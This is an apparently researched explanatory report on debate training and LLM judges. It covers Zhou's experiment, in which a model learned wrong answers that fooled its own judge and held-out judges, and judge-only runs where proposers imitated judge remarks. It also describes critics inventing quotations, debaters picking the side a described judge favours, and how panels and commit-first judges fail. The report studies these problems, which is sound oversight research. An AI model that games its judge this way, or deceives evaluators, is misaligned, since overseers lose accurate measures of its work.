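The counts in the 100-answer example approximate those from an experiment that Zhou published in July 2026. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then judged its own answers without seeing a reference answer, scoring each from 0 to 1 and accepting those that scored at least 0.5. The program then used DPO to train the model to prefer accepted answers over rejected answers to the same question.

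Zhou compared the model's final answers to the 1,319 questions of the GSM8K test set, which it had not trained on, with a key that never appeared in any prompt or reward, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor. After two rounds of training, repeated with three random seeds, the acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between them was 73.5 points, close to its ceiling of about 79. When Zhou continued to five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed around 90% and accuracy showed no statistically significant change.

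In the seed that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65.1% to 90.6%.

Because the model was also its own judge, the judge might simply have become more lenient. To check this, Zhou froze the judge from before training and showed it the answers from after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 89% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training. The answers had changed in a way that fooled even the original judge. The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the ones it had accepted before, and neatly laid out, with arithmetic mistakes.

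Zhou ran a control with the same algorithm and data, but with an exact match against the reference answer as the reward instead of the judge's verdict. In this comparison, training on the judge's verdict raised the acceptance rate by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. Training on the exact match raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy by less than one point. So the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO itself. The small gain in accuracy suggests that this training could not teach the model much mathematics whatever the reward, which may partly explain why persuasion was easier to learn.

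Several features of the experiment made a large gap likely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's private thinking and requiring a bare structured reply. When the same model could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 83.6%, so the gap could be at most 16.4 points; it was 8.6. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions the model already answered well, the gap was slightly negative. The judge also had at most 256 tokens for its scores and explanation, which left little space to work through a problem.

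The training also had no opponent. Zhou calls it self-play because one model both wrote and judged the answers, but the model was not rewarded for pointing out errors, so the setup is closer to the judge-only baseline than to debate. Zhou notes that a critic, which is a separate mechanism, might expose such errors. The experiment is evidence about how a model changes when a judge's approval is its only source of reward.

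The drift did not happen every time. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using five random seeds. In three runs the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. The settings were identical, so a developer who ran the training once and found no drift could not rule it out in the next run.

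Zhou also proposes a risk score, b(1 − p), that a developer can calculate before training. It is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts. The score broadly separated safe settings from unsafe ones but was less reliable among similar settings. Of four sizes of Qwen3 model, the 8B version had the lowest score, about 0.30, because its judge was the strictest at the start, but its gap after training was the second largest, at 62 points. A judge's strictness towards the wrong answers a model writes before training is limited evidence of how it will treat the wrong answers the model writes afterwards.

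The same kind of drift appears without training. Zhou had a 1.7B version of Qwen3 write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then picked programs that the same model approved. The gap was 20 points for a single program and 59 points for the one picked from all 16, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment on programming problems, stronger selection by a judge lowered accuracy.

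An audit must score more answers to detect a smaller change. If a model is right about 30% of the time, scoring 128 answers measures its accuracy to within about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 60 points, but not the 2-point difference that Kenton and colleagues found between debate and the baseline. Measuring that difference to within 2 points either way would take about 3,700 independent answers from each model.

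### Measuring the judge once

A developer with a limited supply of known answers might measure a and b before training, then use the correction formula to estimate accuracy from later acceptance rates. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the new questions are harder or easier than those used to measure a and b, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct.

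That condition can fail even between two ordinary models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers to university-level multiple-choice questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, a − b for one judge was 0.09 when it graded Gemma's answers and 0.38 when it graded Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the harder of the two subjects, using one set of error rates for both models made the better model appear, with high confidence, to be the worse one.

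Training against the judge breaks the condition more thoroughly, because the reward selects for wrong answers that the judge accepts. Zhou's figures show how badly the correction can fail. Before training, a was about 0.964 and b was 0.651, so a − b was 0.313. Applying the formula to the initial acceptance rate gives

(0.716 − 0.651) / 0.313 ≈ 0.21

which is almost exactly the true accuracy. Applying it with the same a and b to the acceptance rate after training gives

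(0.938 − 0.651) / 0.313 ≈ 0.92

The developer would report an accuracy of 92% for a model that was right 20% of the time. The error would have been about as large without the correction, so the measurement at the start of training would have made the developer more confident without making the estimate more accurate. The labelled answers are useful only if they come from the current model, and a developer who labels those can simply count how many are right.

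### Drift in answers and drift in verdicts

The key can measure two kinds of drift, which need not happen together. The proposer's answers can become less accurate, which lowers p. The judge's verdicts can become a worse guide to the truth, which lowers a − b and usually the correlation coefficient.

The acceptance formula links them. It can be written as

acceptance rate = b + p(a − b)

If a and b stay constant and a is larger than b, the acceptance rate rises only when accuracy rises. So when the acceptance rate rises while accuracy falls or stays level, a or b must have risen, which means the verdicts have drifted. In a run without a critic, this drift in the verdicts is therefore what lets drifting answers earn more reward.

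The judge's verdicts can drift towards falsehood before the proposer's answers do. In the judge-only runs of Kenton and colleagues, the verdicts became steadily less reliable, while the accuracy of the answers kept rising for a time before it fell. Using the key to score only the answers would have missed the problem during that time. In the four-turn debates with Qwen3-30B, only the verdicts drifted, and the answers kept improving.

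Zhou's result is harder to classify. The answers were no less accurate after training, so by the measure of p they had not drifted. But the wrong answers had become more convincing, at least to a language model. If they were also more convincing to people, users would catch fewer of the model's mistakes, even though it made no more of them than before. A developer could detect this change by measuring b, but not by measuring accuracy alone.

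Averages can also look good just before answers start to drift. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of ordinary wrong answers, and 98% of wrong answers that use a particular trick. At first, 50 of 100 answers are correct, 49 are ordinary wrong ones and one uses the trick. The judge accepts about 22% of all wrong answers, so a − b is 0.68. But answers that use the trick get more reward on average than correct ones, so training will make them more common and the other two kinds rarer. In the baseline of Kenton and colleagues, imitations of the judge's remarks spread through almost all of the proposer's solutions in this way. An audit at the start of training would have found few or none, so a developer has to repeat the audit during training.

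### When the key is wrong

All of these measurements assume that the key is right. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found label errors throughout the popular question sets used to test language models, and revised examples from fifteen of them to produce cleaner versions.

A faulty key can create the appearance of drift. Suppose the judge is perfect and the key has the wrong reference answer for 5% of the questions. If the proposer gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, the judge accepts those 700, but the key marks about 35 of them wrong. The key also marks the 300 wrong answers as wrong, so the judge seems to have accepted 35 of 335 wrong answers, or 10%. If the proposer improves and gets 950 right, the key marks about 47 of those wrong, along with the 50 that really are wrong, and the judge seems to have accepted almost half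 of the 97. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the key's falls from 0.92 to 0.70, even though the judge is still perfect and the only change is that the proposer has become more accurate. As real mistakes become rare, the mistakes in the key account for a larger share of the answers it marks wrong.

Errors of this size cannot explain Zhou's result. The proposer was wrong about 80% of the time, and a key with 5% of its answers wrong could account for at most 5 points of a 73.5-point gap. Faulty keys could distort the smaller differences in the debate experiments more, if the errors favour one method over another.

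Programming problems have a similar fault, because their key is a set of tests and the tests may not match the written task. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, and ambiguous instructions in 208. After they repaired the tasks, their judges' measured accuracy was 20 to 25 points higher. In a later and broader review, Elasky and colleagues flagged 646 tasks, or 57%. Language models did most of that review, and it may have flagged ambiguity too readily, but it independently flagged nine of ten faults that users of BigCodeBench had already reported.

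One task was to generate a random value for each day in a range, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten values, but the test checked for nine because it subtracted the first date from the last. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten values and the judge accepted them, but the test failed both, so the statistics count the judge as accepting wrong answers. Another test required a program to save three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows, so every working program failed.

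Faults like these make it hard to interpret a result from the same researchers. Elasky and Nakasako had two debaters each propose a program. After reading the debate, the judge endorsed 90% of the programs marked wrong, compared with 30% when it saw the programs alone. They thought the judge took two confident debaters answering each other's objections as a sign that one of them must be right. Elasky and colleagues later attributed the increase to faults in the tasks and tests. In their view, debate suffers more from such faults than other setups do, because the critic gains by exploiting any mismatch between the instructions and the tests. Scoring the same debates against the corrected tests would show how much of the increase came from the judge.

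The team abandoned APPS and OMNI-Math, as well as BigCodeBench, because their labels were poor. It kept AnswerBench-IMO, a set of olympiad problems, after correcting the answers. It had also noticed that models' scores on several easier sets stopped rising at about the level where the remaining disagreements with the key were due to errors in the key. Beyond that level, a higher score would mean that the model was reproducing the key's mistakes.

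Even an answer key with no errors may miss careless reasoning, because it covers only the final answer. In a trial mathematics debate by Elasky and colleagues, the task was to find the largest possible value of a ratio involving a sequence of numbers. The proposer assumed without proof that the ratio is largest when the sequence falls in equal steps, and its whole solution depended on that assumption. The critic confirmed the arithmetic but accepted the assumption without checking it. The final number matched the key, so the answer counted as correct, as would a judge that accepted it. In a debate on another problem, the critic approved an equally unexamined argument, and the final number was wrong. The critic was just as careless in both debates, but the key registered a failure only in the second.

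Proposers could therefore drift towards worse arguments without affecting any of the measures above. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions throughout training, but the share of its right answers that depend on an unproved step rises from 10% to 40%. The share of questions with both a right answer and a sound argument then falls from 67.5% to 45%. Accuracy doesn't change, and if the judge keeps accepting those answers, neither do the acceptance rate, the gap or the correlation coefficient. This matters little in a competition where only the final answer counts, but people often need to rely on the argument in a research plan or a safety assessment.

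## What is lost when there is no answer key

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write plans for medical trials. Nobody has an answer key for such plans, so a program cannot score them. The developer has read about the 2026 debate experiments on mathematics and programming, and reasons as follows:

1. The debate reward never used the answer key.
2. A procedure that never uses the key will run unchanged on questions that have none.
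3. Whatever the procedure achieved when researchers had a key to look at, it will also achieve when they have none.

If all three premises are true, debate training is ready for trial plans.

Premise 1 is true. In the main experiments of all three 2026 groups, the judge's verdict alone determined which solutions succeeded.

Premise 2 is true of the learning algorithm, which would produce the same weights if the key were deleted, but the debate game would have to change for tasks that have no key. Kenton and colleagues designed their game for questions with one right answer. They tell the proposer that every question is solvable, penalise solutions without a marked final answer, and have the judge decide only whether that answer is correct. A trial plan has no final answer, and some trials cannot be done well at all. The developer would have to write a new criterion for the judge, without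 an accuracy score to show whether it works.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and Kenton and colleagues call it the most critical of their open questions. Some evidence already counts against it, because changing only the judge can change the result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it. Most of the AI judges had no comparable gain from debates by the same model on the same statements. A developer who tested debate on people and then replaced them with a cheaper AI judge could have lost the benefit. The researchers could detect this difference between judges only because they knew which statements were true.

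Premise 3 may still hold for trial plans, but the developer cannot check this directly. The missing key also affects several decisions in any training run.

### Decisions that depend on accuracy

Without an answer key, it is harder to decide when to stop training. In the judge-only baseline of Kenton and colleagues, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked, so a developer who kept the model with the highest reward would have kept one from well past the peak. Copying the stopping point from the mathematics runs would not help. Accuracy declined sooner with a weaker judge and with fewer training questions, so the right stopping point for trial plans could be much earlier or later.

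The developer also has to choose the rules of the debate. On formal proofs, the version of Arcadia Alignment's game with a critic and no rebuttal produced the most accurate proofs but the lowest scores from the judge. A developer choosing by the judge's scores would have ranked the most accurate version last. Choosing the version with the lowest scores would be no more reliable, because a critic that persuades the judge to reject everything produces the lowest scores.

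Suppose the judge accepted 61% of the plans earlier in the run and now accepts 40%. The proposer may have become worse, with its accuracy falling from 60% to 25% while the judge's standards stayed the same. Or the critic may have learned to talk the judge out of good plans, while the proposer's accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. In the first case, the developer should go back to an earlier model. In the second, going back would lose the ten-point gain in accuracy, so the developer should restrain the critic or leave the run alone.

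Without an answer key, mistakes are possible in both directions. In the judge-only baseline, reward rose while accuracy fell. In the four-turn debates with Qwen3-30B, the verdicts became worse while accuracy rose.

Reading the debates helps to some extent. In the baseline, the proposer filled its solutions with remarks that imitated the judge, which a developer would notice without a key. But debates can also make a run look worse than it is. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and let the proposer reply, the critic invented quotations, and the proposer answered with accusations in capital letters. The proposer was still more accurate than under the other rules they tried with that judge, but a developer who had only the transcripts would probably have cancelled the run.

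Finally, the developer needs to know whether debate improves answers enough to justify its drawbacks. It takes more training steps than the baseline. The two roles may also interfere with each other when they share weights, and giving each role its own weights would double the memory required. On mathematics, the benefit at the peak was about two percentage points, which Kenton and colleagues could measure only with a key. Without one, the developer could ask the judge to compare answers from the two finished models, but the judge-only model was trained throughout to get that judge's approval. The developer also could not tell how much room for improvement remained, which Kenton and colleagues estimated by training another model on answer-key reward.

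### A method that holds its peak

Kenton and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. With debate, accuracy climbed and then levelled off, so the last model in a run was about as good as the best one. A developer using such a method can train until later versions no longer win more often than earlier ones, which can be measured without a key, and keep the final model without having to find the peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without a key has to rely on training that ends with a good model.

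Stability also makes the other losses less serious. If debate rarely goes wrong, there is less to diagnose. Comparing debate with the baseline is also easier, because only the final models matter, and the baseline's final model is worse than its best. The evidence for stability is that accuracy held up in four runs with different word limits or instructions for the critic, and that debate remained more robust than the baseline when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers.

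Kenton and colleagues describe debate as sustaining its peak "by default", but they also write that, with current models, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" unless something restrains the players. In their runs, they restrained the critic with a word limit, because without one it had won almost every debate. So the stable method is debate with a suitable limit, and they needed the answer key to learn that their limits were suitable.

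The developer with the trial plans would also need a limit, probably longer than any that Kenton and colleagues tested. Only an accuracy curve would show whether that limit was too loose or too tight.

The judge's verdicts also worsened during debate training, though more slowly than in the baseline. This decline did not reduce the proposer's accuracy in these runs, but it might in a run several times longer. A developer without an answer key would not notice the drop in accuracy, even by comparing the win rates of earlier and later versions.

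All of this evidence comes from competition-style mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect that, on questions without an objective answer, a judge will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a merely plausible argument. A better test would be to choose the word limit and instructions using mathematics questions, train on a different kind of question, and check the answer key for those questions only after training. If accuracy held up, a developer would have some reason to trust the method on a third kind.

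### A proof that honesty wins

If researchers could prove that honest play wins the debate game, training a model to win would also make it honest, and nobody would have to test its answers.

The 2018 proposal contained a proof of this kind, but it assumed perfect players. Real players face the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it is not, but neither can find a factor. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. In the example of counting primes, a perfect Bob could always pick the false half. Here he has to guess each time a claim is divided, so he usually ends up disputing a true claim and loses, even though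 both debaters knew from the start that Alice was wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob states how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then picks a claim on which she thinks Bob is mistaken, and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until only a small one is left, which a person checks. If Alice named the right direction, she earns the size of Bob's error, and otherwise she loses that amount. (In the earlier rounds, the program compares Bob's probability with the one that his next answers imply, and it pays smaller sums.)

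Bob can now respond well to the ten ranges by giving each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a person could check that claim, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once. Her average gain would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw where nobody can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly if three conditions hold. It must be able to answer every smaller claim it raises. Its arguments must be stable, so that slight errors in those claims seldom overturn the conclusion. The players must also be close to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover chooses its best strategy, knowing that the estimator will respond as well as possible.

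Most usefully for a developer without a key, the proof connects accuracy to the prover's average payoff. Against a good enough estimator,

payoff ≤ accuracy / ρ^(d+1) + η

where d is the number of levels, η is an allowance for the estimator's imperfection, and ρ measures stability. (If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.) With ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^(d+1) is 256. If η is negligible and the prover's average payoff is 0.0035, it must be right on at least 0.0035 × 256, or about 90%, of the questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer can "read off whether training has succeeded" from the payoff, which would amount to an audit without a key.

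This reading would be difficult in practice, because an error of 0.0002 in the payoff changes the estimated accuracy in the example by five points. If the payoffs of single debates had a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing the standard error to that size would take about 260,000 debates, each ending with a human check.

A more serious problem is that the inequality holds only against an estimator that responds well. A dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a poor estimator, so a high payoff does not show that the prover is honest. The developer could freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the payoff falls, the earlier figure was misleading. If it doesn't, either the prover is honest or the estimator has failed to learn.

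An earlier version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, strengthens the guarantee. Its protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Alice again splits her claim, and Bob either shows that her argument depends too delicately on its parts or picks a part at random to dispute. Suppose Alice says that most papers on a topic support her claim, and marks two-thirds of them as supporting it. If at most half of them do, she has mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks from the two-thirds she marked, so he finds a mislabelled one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she had marked 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob could win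 by pointing that out.

The researchers expect a dominant strategy to be easier to train towards than a Stackelberg equilibrium. But in a three-level debate like this one, Bob may catch a lie only once in 64 attempts, so he would need about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it. The proof defines truth by human judgement on the smallest claims, and does not cover cases where that judgement is wrong.

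### Winning strategies that training does not find

A winning honest strategy can exist without training ever finding it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show this with a small game. The players face the same yes-or-no question in every round, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. With the strong argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic replies, and with the weak one, the judge gives whichever answer the critic names. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when it loses.

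Suppose the critic always repeats the proposer's answer. With a probability of 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. The critic could then win immediately by naming the opposite answer, but because it agrees instead, the judge accepts the wrong answer in every round and the proposer never has a reason to change. On average over many runs, the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds but loses at most 1.5 rounds in total, however long the game lasts, so a developer looking at its record would see almost nothing but wins.

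One common definition of good play allows even a critic this passive. If the goal is to minimise worst-case losses, every critic is equally good, because a proposer with a correct answer and the strong argument beats them all in every round. Lechner and colleagues recommend minimising regret instead, which for the critic counts only the lost rounds it could have won. In their game this solves the problem, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. They construct another game in which players who minimise regret can still be wrong in half of the rounds, although two cooperating players would make at most one mistake.

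These games are contrived, and a critic rewarded for every round it wins will probably learn to disagree, as the critics in the 2026 training runs did. Another result in the same paper is more relevant to real judges. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after each round, and in the long run its error rate approaches the rate of faulty feedback. In debate, the learner sees only verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which k wrong verdicts cause mistakes in proportion to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. If d is 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of a thousand wrong answers.

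In *When Debate Fails* (June 2026), Guan and Hou report what they describe as the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used reading-comprehension questions with known answers and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same model and were trained separately, with the estimator updated in every iteration and the prover, by reinforcement learning, in every fifth. Guan and Hou conclude that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies", either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into play that reveals nothing about the truth. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach.

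Their measurements suggest that the models learned very little. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, the prover's behaviour stayed close to that of the untrained model, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level. The models seem more likely to have failed to learn the game than to have found a dishonest way to win it. Guan and Hou argue that scale does not explain the failure, but they list small models and limited computing power first among their limitations. They also say that the results do not refute the protocol.

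Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training the estimator directly on labels. A stronger language model decided whether each smaller claim was true, whereas in the theory a person checks only the last claim. Even with these labels, the estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. Guan and Hou could tell from the labels that their estimator fell short of what the proof assumes. Without labels, a developer relying on the proof could not have checked whether its guarantee applied to the run.

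### Questions on which experts disagree

The questions discussed so far have each had a right answer that the developer did not know. Some questions may have no agreed answer, but public disagreement alone does not show which ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers claims about COVID-19 on which many people hold strong and opposing beliefs. The researchers could still score the judges because they had reference answers, and they found that debate made the judges more accurate than advice from a single AI did.

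The difficulty is greater when specialists disagree. Suppose that in each of 100 trial plans, 60% of specialists would give the comparison group a placebo and the rest would give it an existing treatment. During training, the model changes from always recommending the placebo to always recommending the existing treatment. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0% if the key follows the majority, but rises from 0% to 100% if the key follows the minority. If the program instead compares each recommendation with the view of a randomly chosen specialist, agreement falls from 60% to 40%. The developer cannot say whether the model has drifted towards falsehood without first deciding which of these scores to use.

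Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on questions without an answer key, mostly moral dilemmas. They point out that earlier experiments treated lying as defending the answer marked wrong in the key. They propose that, on a question without a key, a debater lies when it defends a position it believes is false. They therefore asked four models for their views on 300 questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded.

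Before some debates, Carro and colleagues gave a model a description of a judge who would disagree with its view, then let it choose which side to defend. In one case, a model that put duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge described, although the model that judged the debates had instructions to be objective. By the researchers' definition, a model that argues for a side it disagrees with is lying, whichever side is right.

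Some faults can be detected even without an answer key. When the debaters spoke in turn, for example, counting wins showed that the second speaker had a significant advantage. Other findings are harder to interpret. The models won more often when they defended their own views, but when another AI model compared pairs of arguments, it rated the ones that went against the writer's own view as better, especially in clarity and relevance. On mathematics questions, researchers could check whether the wins or the ratings agreed more often with the key, but a moral dilemma has no key. If training taught a model to take whichever side its judge favoured, it would win more debates, and researchers could not detect the problem from a drop in accuracy.

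## Substitutes for an answer key on questions without agreed answers

A developer who trains debaters on trial plans or moral dilemmas has no answer key and must check the judge's verdicts against something else. Researchers have tried or suggested six substitutes, from a few questions with known answers to expert opinion. A substitute can expose a wrong verdict only if it does not make the same mistake as the judge, so the source of each substitute's errors matters most.

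### Known answers mixed into the training questions

The team that trained Qwen3-30B expected most questions in a realistic run to have no answer key, but noted that a developer could still regularly score a sample of questions with known answers and would then see judge accuracy fall. For example, 500 of 10,000 training questions might be mathematics problems with reference answers, while the rest ask for trial plans. The judge's verdict would set the reward for all 10,000, and a separate program would regularly check the answers to the 500 mathematics problems against the key.

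This audit would catch tricks that work on any question. In the judge-only baseline of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer added remarks imitating the judge to nearly every solution. A model that learned this trick on trial plans would probably use it on mathematics too, where the program would record the wrong answers the judge accepted.

The audit would miss drift that affects only the plans. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct mathematics solutions and 20% of wrong ones, but 80% of trial plans, sound or not. The reward then favours correct answers in mathematics but gives the model no reason to write sound plans. Accuracy on the 500 problems rises, and the developer concludes that training is going well. The model can easily tell a mathematics problem from a request for a plan, so it can learn to solve the problems correctly while writing plans that are only persuasive.

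Arcadia Alignment saw accuracy fall on programming problems but not on grid puzzles, so a developer who had audited only the puzzles would have missed the decline.

The audit questions also have to be about as hard as the trial plans. A model that gets 95% of the audit questions right can show a judge-truth gap of at most 5 points on them, but if it gets most of its trial plans wrong, the gap on the plans could be 70 points. The developer, however, has no way to measure how often the plans are wrong.

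### A stronger judge held in reserve

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest using "a held-out more powerful LLM judge as a proxy for ground truth" on questions without an answer key, while training a smaller proposer against a smaller judge. The stronger judge never rewards the proposer, so the proposer has no direct incentive to fool it.

Zhou tested whether this kind of separation is enough. After Qwen3-4B had learned to write wrong arithmetic answers that it accepted as judge, Zhou showed its answers to other models not used in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one training run. The panel accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it.

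| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including the 14B model, which is more than three times the size of the proposer. Zhou's figures imply that this model's overall acceptance rate rose from about 65% to about 80%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. A developer who used the acceptance rate to measure accuracy would have reported a gain of about 15 points.

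Llama's verdicts would have given more warning. Its overall acceptance rate rose only from about 54% to about 58%, while the training judge's rose from 72% to 94%. A developer can see this divergence without a key. But with only the 14B model and Llama, the developer would have seen a large improvement under one judge and almost none under the other, with no way to decide between them.

A panel of judges fails as a substitute for an answer key when its members are persuaded by the same things. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of wrong answers that look plausible and 10% of those that look careless, and that wrong answers are split evenly between the two kinds. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Because they tend to fail on the same answers, the rate is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2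 = 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the rate rises to 0.9³ = 72.9%.

Zhou proves a general version of this for every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. The measurements fit the argument. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if they had erred independently at the rates in the table. The panel's 55% is also the lowest figure from three training runs, which averaged 65%.

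When Zhou rewarded the model only for answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, accuracy did not change, but the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. The 14B model, which was still held out, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of three to seven AI judges read a debate and then voted or discussed it. None of these arrangements significantly improved the panel's accuracy. In discussions among copies of one model, minorities that started out right abandoned their answer more often than minorities that started out wrong corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which is some reason to prefer a mixed panel.

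Zhou's test is hard on the idea in one respect, because the strongest current models would solve these grade-school problems and reject the wrong answers, however well presented. But such a judge succeeds because it can work out the answers itself, and nobody knows whether it could do the same for a trial plan. The suggestion from Kenton and colleagues is most useful in research, where a leading model can check experiments on much smaller ones. A developer training its own strongest model has no stronger one to hold in reserve.

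### A judge that answers before it compares

Zhou also found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the proposer's. When the judge was told only to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Making the same judge write down its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%. Both tests used 128 questions and kept the proposer's answer in view. The judge could already do the arithmetic, but when it calculated with an answer in front of it, it tended to arrive at that answer.

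A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved these problems 93% of the time when it could not see the proposer's answer, so an independent judge should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The 71.9% rate is about ten times that limit, too high for a judge that had recomputed the answers. Zhou then used the judge's independent answers to set the reward, and over three training runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the change prevented drift without teaching the model more mathematics.

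*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the defence on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, with each round building on the two best programs from the previous one. Half of a program's score came from tests visible during the search, and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel also ran hidden tests, which did not affect selection, and counted how many of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

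In one task, the program had to merge intervals that overlap or touch. With an ordinary judge, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals with a gap between them, so that (1, 2) and (3, 4) became (1, 4). The judge described what the responsible line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to write its own program first, no failing program scored well in either run.

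In another task, reading durations written as text, the defence increased the number of high-scoring failures, from 37 and 41 with the ordinary judge to 50 and 75 with the judge that answered first. The judge's own program accepted badly formed text that it should have rejected, and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. Selection pushed the programs towards the judge's answer, including this mistake. In one run, the selected programs ended with exactly the same pass rate as the judge's program, while their score was 0.99. In the other run, their pass rate recovered to 96%.

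Gozel is cautious about how far this generalises. Two of the four tasks showed no gap under any judge, and the programs settled on the judge's exact pass rate in only one of two runs. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and has published the programs' scores and the hidden tests so that others can check the results.

A test that took little compute predicted where the defence would work. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and scored the attempts with the hidden tests. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three attempts, and neither it nor Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the duration task. Haiku solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs. This undermines the assumption that a more powerful model makes a better held-out judge. It also suggests that Opus was lucky on the interval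 task, since two of its three attempts were wrong and training could have copied one of those instead. But scoring the attempts requires hidden tests, which are a kind of answer key, so a developer can't use this method on questions without agreed answers, where it is most needed.

The rule also limits what debate can achieve. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' runs could solve 66.7% of the questions on its own, so under this rule it would reject the correct answer to about a third of them because its own answer would be different. A proposer that had become more accurate than the judge would lose reward on the questions it got right and the judge got wrong, and the critic would have little to do.

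Trial plans raise a further difficulty because two good plans rarely match. Zhou suggests that a judge might instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests, but leaves this for future work. Before reading a proposal, a judge could list what any sound trial needs. That would catch a plan that distracts the judge from a missing comparison group, but not a fault the list doesn't cover. Few developers even make the judge commit to an answer first. Gozel examined 24 default judge setups in eight popular evaluation tools and found none that did. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer in view, which Zhou had found ineffective.

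### Matches between earlier and later versions

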